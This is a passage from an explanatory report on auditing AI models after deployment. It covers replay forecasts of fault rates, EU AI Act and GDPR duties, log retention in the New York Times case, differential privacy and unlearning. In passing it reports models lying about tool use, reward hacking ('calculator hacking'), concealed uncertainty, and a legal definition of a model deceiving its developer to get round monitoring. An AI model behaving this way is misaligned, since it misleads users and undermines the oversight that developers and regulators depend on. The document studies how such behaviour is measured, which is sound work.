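OpenAI's method simulates only one reply. In real use the customer would answer that reply, and the conversation might then go differently from the old one. The prefix also contains the old model's earlier replies, so the new model takes over a conversation that it might have handled differently from the start. A model that gradually makes a lonely user dependent on it is unlikely to do so in one message. For encouraging harmful emotional reliance, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 32.1, although other flaws in the simulation may explain that gap. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

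They measured how much changes in the conversations mattered. They had GPT-5.4 respond to one set of prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations and another set from its own real conversations. Any difference between the two results comes from the prefixes, which reflect both changes in what people asked and their reactions to GPT-5.4's earlier replies. A difference between the second result and GPT-5.4's rates in real use comes from the simulation.

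The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they used different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, a problem OpenAI has since fixed. This is encouraging, because fixing software is easier for a developer than predicting what users will do.

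But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served similar people in similar ways. If the shop's next agent could cancel orders as well as refund them, few old conversations would contain requests to cancel, so the replay would show little about how the agent handled them. Fault rates also drift while a single model is in use. For a typical fault, this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next, though OpenAI's updates to its system prompts may have contributed to it. Williams and colleagues now think using only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error.

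### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted fault rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. The predictions were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

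Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although the conversations were older than the model. The forecasts are still rough, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six faults connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and about two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages.

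Outside researchers also rarely see reasoning traces. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the traces from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on what the model was unsure of.

Anyone can put the same conversations to models from different companies using WildChat, a public collection. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, their ranking almost matched Petri's. This is surprising, because Petri invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour while WildChat contains ordinary requests. Both may be measuring general quality more than dangerous tendencies. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour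 OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### When the developer checks its own forecasts

For the private version, OpenAI chooses the faults, writes the grader's instructions, holds the conversations and counts the results. Outsiders can hold the company to a forecast it publishes before release, as long as it later publishes the comparison. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI used replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content. In the GPT-5.6 card, it said it had since changed its simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with what happened.

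Instead, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the result with the real rates. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulation, but the conversations exist only after release, so it doesn't show whether a forecast made beforehand was right. The company also accepted a predicted change as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of faults it tested, so with 20 faults, up to about two could pass by chance.

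OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. For GPT-5.6, the grader judged misalignment from the reasoning trace. If it did the same for Astra, some of the drop could come from Astra's shorter and less revealing traces. Counting only faults visible in the agent's actions, such as deleted files or borrowed passwords, would show how much of the improvement remained.

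## Legal duties to keep logs and explain decisions

OpenAI can decide whether to publish a forecast, and it chose to let METR read its transcripts. But EU law already requires banks to explain some automated decisions to the people they affect, and from December 2027 it may also require banks to keep the logs of AI models that score loan applicants.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

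The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its logging and explanation duties to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, includes systems for hiring, education, policing, border control and access to essential services such as credit. The second consists of AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The bank's loan model belongs to the first group. The online shop's refund agent belongs to neither, so the Act doesn't require the shop to log anything about the $480. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers outside the EU if they sell their systems there.

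Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect and postponed many of them. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the law postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

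| Duty | Who has it | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer | The same |
| Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Report and investigate serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 on paper |
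| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer, for most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The 2026 dates for Articles 72, 73 and 86 may have little practical effect, because these articles apply only to high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III, which doesn't contain the three articles. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* accordingly lists incident reporting as in force since August 2026.

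Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On the most natural reading, someone whose bank refuses her a loan in December 2026 can't yet rely on Article 86, though a lawyer could argue otherwise.

The exemption for systems already on the market gives providers a reason not to change older models. A loan model first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design didn't change significantly, and later copies of the same model would be exempt too. A provider that reviewed its logs, found a fault and redesigned the model would have to comply in full. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change. For systems meant for public authorities, the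 exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### What the logs must contain

*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

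The provider of a loan model has to work out for itself which events are relevant. The three purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person it affects, so a log of errors, version changes and daily refusal rates might serve all three without showing that one applicant's income field was blank.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* adds that financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Six months should be long enough to review a decision if the applicant complains promptly, but it may be too short to discover that a model has treated one group unfairly, which can take years of decisions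 to show up in the statistics.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order some companies to keep all the data it needs to check their compliance. This power mainly covers AI systems whose provider also built the general-purpose model they run on, and AI systems that are part of very large online platforms.

Technical standards should eventually specify more precisely what to record. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in final draft in September 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting their own, prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission accepts a European standard and lists it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. An ISO standard doesn't have this effect unless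 it goes through the same process. White & Case said in its 2026 briefing that many of the standards and guidelines for high-risk systems were still in development.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 comes closest to a general duty to review an AI system's behaviour after the fact. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that the provider must collect and review experience from the system's use. The provider must also plan in advance how it will do so. The Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

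Article 73 covers serious incidents, which are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the loan model refused applicants because of their ethnic origin, that could be a serious incident even though nobody was physically hurt. A single refusal caused by a blank field probably would not be.

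The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the AI system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* puts the deadline at no more than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the first report may be incomplete. This allowance is useful because investigations can be slow. METR and Redwood's three visits to OpenAI alone spanned more than two weeks. A provider with good logs could establish a likely cause by replay within 15 days, but would rarely have time to trace it to the training data and confirm it by retraining.

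After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. According to ai-act-law.eu, it must tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider could safely replay cases on a copy of the loan model, but retraining the only copy or deleting the files it reads could destroy the evidence. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

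If other EU rules already require equivalent reports, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives critical infrastructure as an example.

### Gaps in incident investigation

These rules depend on someone noticing an incident and recognising it as serious. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU definition mostly leaves out near misses. If a clerk noticed that the loan model was about to refuse every applicant from one district and stopped it, the provider would have nothing to report, although the fault would be the same. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely used system does this for AI. California's law on frontier models goes a little further by also counting cases where a model deceives its developer to get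 round monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition.

Detection has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Yet there has been little work on helping members of the public who know nothing about the technology to report harm. For example, someone whose application is refused without explanation may not know that a model was involved.

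There is also no agreement on whether an incident report should contain enough evidence to find the cause, or only enough to show that someone should investigate. In one template, the Commission first asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definitive cause for the final report. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposes asking for detailed categories of cause from the start. The Commission's approach is more realistic because causal tests take a long time, but it works only if the later investigation is thorough. The Commission also asks for details that identify the system, such as its serial number and software version, but these would not be enough for an outsider to replay a decision.

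An outsider who wanted more evidence about a model would have to ask its provider, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for handing it over. A deployer, such as a bank, has a similar problem. It may know about the harm first, but Article 73 of the EU AI Act places the duty to investigate on the provider.

### The right to an explanation in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already gives the applicant rights over automated decisions, so she doesn't have to wait for the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, she can give her point of view, contest the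 result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, indicated that the customer could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and a federal court found that it had not done so adequately. The Vienna authorities declined to enforce that decision because they thought the agency had already provided enough. When the customer challenged this, the Vienna court noticed that the agency's disclosures suggested the customer's credit was particularly good. It asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

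The Court answered that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The explanation is meant to let people check that their data are correct and challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result.

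Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information, which may include a formula like the agency's, to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

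The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case reported in 2026 that the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them.

### Article 86 and American credit notices

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover decisions that a person really makes. If a loan officer considered the model's score along with other evidence and then refused the applicant, Article 22 would probably not apply. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers such cases, because it applies to decisions that the deployer based on the system's output. If the applicant considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the bank has to explain the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision". Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

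An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concluded that it could still be useful. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording demands less. A bank might describe the model's role as "the score counted for half of our assessment" without saying what lowered the score.

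Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a computer to decide. The current rules are in Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with significant effects | Based on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit and other adverse credit decisions |
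| Who explains | The organisation that made the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
| When | On request, normally within a month | On request | Normally within 30 days of a completed application; the lender may instead tell the applicant that she can ask for the reasons |
| What | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |

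An American lender that rejects an applicant must name the factors that mattered most, not just say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule says that listing more than four factors is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her or what would have changed the result. A notice that gives "income" as a reason would therefore be acceptable, even though she couldn't learn from it that the income field was blank.

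### Whether technical explanations are enough

Legal scholars have disagreed since before the GDPR applied about whether it gives people a right to explanation. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it gave people only a right to general information about how a system works, because only a non-binding recital explicitly mentions explaining a particular decision. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that this supports a right to explanation. The Court's ruling is much closer to Selbst and Powles's view.

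The Court's ruling also helps the case for counterfactual explanations, which Wachter proposed with other colleagues later that year. Telling an applicant what income would have got her the loan is roughly what the Court suggested. But a single counterfactual might not satisfy the Court, because it shows one way to get a different result without explaining the principles the bank applied.

Attribution scores fit the American rule better, because a lender can rank the factors and report those that counted most against the applicant. But the lender still has to choose a baseline, and for scoring systems the commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. If a lender chooses the second group and its members also tend to have low incomes, income may not appear among the reasons. Two lenders could therefore use the same model, follow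 the rules and give the same applicant different reasons.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for legal disputes because the company chooses the explanation method and its settings. The company wants to defend its decision, while the applicant wants to challenge it. Their objection is strong when the applicant sees only the explanation, but weaker if an authority can also examine the model, as it can in a trade-secret dispute under C-203/22, and check the explanation against it.

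A readable model would avoid much of the problem. If a bank used a short points system, as Rudin recommends, it could state in a few lines the procedure it actually applied. This would be much harder for a bank that let a language model decide. It would probably need to replay the decision, and Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to include the full input needed to do so.

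## Consent, privacy and deletion when logs are reused

A bank that wants to replay any refused application would keep the complete input to every decision, for years if possible. But the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for a stated purpose, hold no more than that purpose needs, and delete or anonymise it afterwards. For a single complaint, the bank can usually keep the data it needs and still comply, and the AI Act's minimum retention periods will give it a legal reason to keep some logs. The conflict is harder to resolve when a company wants to train its next model on everyone's logs.

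### Why permission to provide a service does not cover training

The coffee machine customer wrote to the shop to get a refund. The shop needs her message to deal with the complaint, so it can rely on its contract with her as the legal basis for using it. Training a model is a different purpose and needs its own legal basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, wrote in its 2019 guidelines that a company generally can't justify using data to improve its service as necessary for the contract. In practice, the shop would have to rely on consent or "legitimate interests" to train a model on her message.

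Under EU law, consent requires a clear positive act, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't one. A provider that trains on chats unless users switch a setting off therefore doesn't have their consent. It has to rely on legitimate interests, which means showing that it has a lawful interest, that it can't reasonably achieve its aim with less intrusion, and that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Users can also object to this use of their chats.

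Since 2024, European regulators have accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training, with conditions. In May 2024, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI must clearly inform users that it may train on what they type. In Opinion 28/2024, published that December, the EDPB agreed that legitimate interests can cover the development of AI models, depending partly on what people could reasonably expect. France's regulator took a similar position in June 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this basis for AI training into the GDPR. Legitimate interests alone do not cover health data, which people often share with chatbots, or other sensitive categories.

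The Board also said that a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data or, in some cases, the model.

In the refund case, the customer dealt with the shop and has probably never heard of the model's provider. The provider normally handles her message on the shop's instructions. If it used the message to train its own models, it would be acting for its own purpose and would need its own legal basis, and she would have no setting through which to object. This is one reason providers usually treat business customers differently.

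### What the providers' terms allow

The terms below date from between June 2025 and November 2026, and providers change them often. OpenAI's retention periods come from its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and Google's terms are from 2025.

| | Does the provider train on it? | How long does the provider keep it? | Who may read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Yes, unless the user switches this off | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Authorised staff, for example to investigate abuse |
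| OpenAI's business plans and API (direct access for software) | Not by default | API logs for 30 days, or not at all under a zero-retention agreement; Enterprise administrators set their own period | Authorised staff, for example to investigate abuse |
| Claude, personal plans | Yes, unless the user switches this off | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Staff, if a chat is flagged for safety |
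| Claude, business plans and API | Not by default | Depends on the contract; since June 2026, 30 days for the most capable models, with an alternative for businesses | Staff, for safety review, unless the customer uses the alternative |
| Google's Gemini app, personal accounts | Yes, unless the user switches this off | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours with the setting off | Human reviewers read some chats, which Google keeps for up to three years |

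Anthropic used to train on personal chats only if users had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The company presented this as giving users control. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may train on the chats of anyone who leaves the setting on. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats.

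Switching off the model-training setting doesn't keep every chat out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may still use conversations flagged for safety review, including for training its safeguards team's models. If a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It never uses "incognito" chats to improve Claude.

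In June 2026 Anthropic extended retention to business customers, including organisations with zero-retention agreements. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it would keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days for safety review, and it promised not to train on them. Many business customers objected. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that on 1 September the company announced a replacement policy that would let businesses control the storage and review of their own data and run automated safety checks without Anthropic's staff reading anything. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reports that by 23 November business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

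Letting each business hold its own logs is clearly better for customers with trade secrets to protect, but it splits up the evidence for reviewers. A provider that holds logs from thousands of businesses can notice the same model making the same mistake for many of them, while a business that holds only its own logs can't.

### When a court overrode deletion

A court can also stop a provider from deleting chats as promised. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train their models, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it repeated their articles to users. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to set aside and keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted from then on.

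The order covered most personal users, smaller business plans and ordinary API customers, and it included chats that users had deleted. OpenAI called this an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. Enterprise customers were exempt. Customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to listed web domains, wherever the users were.

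Meanwhile, the two sides argued about how many logs OpenAI should hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the plaintiffs first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even logs without the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Wang thought the smaller volume, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected users' privacy well enough. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20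 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang said this made the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

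In a motion for sanctions of 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They claim that OpenAI had to replace over a million conversations, about 5% of the sample, because of these deletions, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also allege that OpenAI had long been able to search its logs for their articles while telling the court that it couldn't. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies both violating the order and misrepresenting its abilities. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that, as of 11 November, Stein had not yet decided whether the training was fair use.

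### Removing names, restricting access and reporting totals

Wang relied on the usual safeguards, and each has limits. Software can remove names, addresses and account numbers from a log, but what remains may still identify someone. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with each name replaced by a number. Reporters soon identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname.

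Language models have made it easier to identify people from records published without names. Early in 2026 the researcher Tianshi Li gave models with web search 24 interviews with scientists, taken from a set that Anthropic had published without names. The models linked six of the interviews to particular scientific works, and so to their authors.

A program could remove more detail, but a reviewer may need it. In the refund case, the purchase date helps identify the customer, but it also determines which refund policy applied to her.

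Access controls limit who can read the logs without changing their content. OpenAI let the plaintiffs read the logs under controls meant to stop them copying or printing irrelevant conversations. Such controls fail if someone steals a password or misuses legitimate access, and a court can order a company to open the records to people its users never expected to read them.

A company can also publish only totals, as Clio does when it describes groups of conversations. But comparing totals can reveal information about individuals. If the shop reports 41 complaints that mention a pregnancy, deletes one customer's logs and then reports 40, anyone who knows whose logs were deleted can tell that she mentioned a pregnancy.

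### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from such comparisons. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. A program adds random noise to its result, so that the result would be almost as likely with or without any one person's data. Formally, a randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results,

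P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(D′) ∈ S )

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. Many practical systems use a looser version that lets the guarantee fail with a tiny probability.

With ε = 1, no result can be more than e¹, or 2.72, times as likely with the customer's data as without them. If someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance her complaint was in the data, seeing the result could raise that to at most 2.72 / (1 + 2.72), or 73%. With ε = 8, the limit would be 99.97%.

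The shop could publish its number of wrong refunds with differential privacy at ε = 1 by adding suitable random noise. If each customer counts at most once, the published figure would be within about three of the true one 95% of the time. An error of that size would matter little if the shop had made 400 wrong refunds, but if it had made only one, a reviewer could learn almost nothing from the published figure. Differential privacy is designed to hide individual cases, so it works much better for studying common faults than for finding rare ones.

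The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the program protects single conversations with ε = 1, a user with ten conversations is guaranteed only ε = 10.

Developers can train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding noise to every update. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025, with an ε of about 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. In Google's own comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

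### What deleting a log leaves behind

For most models, deleting a log doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. Training on the log changed the weights slightly, and those changes are mixed with the effects of every other example. Anthropic therefore promises only that it won't use a deleted conversation for future training.

Retraining the model from the start without the deleted log removes the log's influence exactly, but no provider could afford to do that for every request. In 2019 Bourtoule and others proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting a log means retraining only the model that used it, on a twentieth of the data. But each model learns from much less data, so the method is hard to apply to a large language model.

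Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts it to behave as if it had never seen the data. A simple method trains the model to give the deleted text a lower probability, while also training it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities. Tests of these methods have been discouraging:

- Shi and others (2024) tried eight methods on news articles and books. Most stopped the model from repeating the text, but only one avoided serious privacy leaks. A method can push the probability of a text so unnaturally low that an attacker can tell someone deleted it.
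- Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then asked about other forgotten facts that couldn't be worked out from these. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.
- Zhiwei Zhang and others (2024) stored the weights of unlearned models with fewer digits, a common way to save memory. The share of the "forgotten" knowledge the models could still produce rose from 21% to 83% on average.

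Lee and others (2025) had more success by training a fresh or partly scrambled model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model picks up the unlearned model's behaviour but less of its hidden knowledge. This still takes a large share of the computing needed for full retraining.

Most of these tests concern facts or books that the model knew well. A single customer's complaint probably affects the model much less, so there is less to remove, but the removal is also harder to verify.

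Regulators can avoid the problem by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. Settlements followed in 2022 with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and in 2023 with the doorbell camera company Ring, which had trained algorithms on customers' videos without proper consent. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also had to delete its face recognition models that year.

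These settlements covered fairly specialised systems. Deleting a language model that millions of people use would be much more drastic, and a regulator might accept a filter or approximate unlearning instead. Investigators would also be unable to replay the model's decisions after deletion, so they would need to finish their tests first or keep a sealed copy.

### How consent changes the sample

The rules that protect users also limit which logs reviewers can read, and people who refuse review may use a model differently from people who agree. Suppose 60% of users allow their chats to be reviewed, and a fault occurs in 1% of their conversations. The other 40% refuse because they ask about illnesses or legal trouble, and the fault occurs in 3% of their conversations. If both groups use the model equally often, the true rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3%, or 1.8%. Reading more chats from the first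 group would only make the company more confident in the incorrect 1% figure. With no information about the second group, it could conclude only that the true rate is between 0.6% and 40.6%.

Weighting can correct for differences the company has recorded, such as language or country, but not for the reason someone switched the setting off. OpenAI tested its forecasts of fault rates only on users who had left it on, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts are for everyone else.

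The 20 million logs in the Times case have similar gaps. The sample leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. A user trying to get round a newspaper's paywall might well have used a temporary chat or deleted the conversation afterwards. The News Plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI's substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web.

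Even when a user has agreed to let their logs be reused, a log may lack the document that caused the AI's mistake. The chats Anthropic may use for training don't include the raw content of files that Claude read through a connected service such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the conversation.

If it had a legal basis, a provider could check for this bias by running the same scanner on users who refused to let their chats be used for training, and recording only totals with random noise added. It would have to ask businesses that keep logs on their own servers to run the scanner themselves and report the results, and shops with many wrong refunds would have less reason to agree than others.
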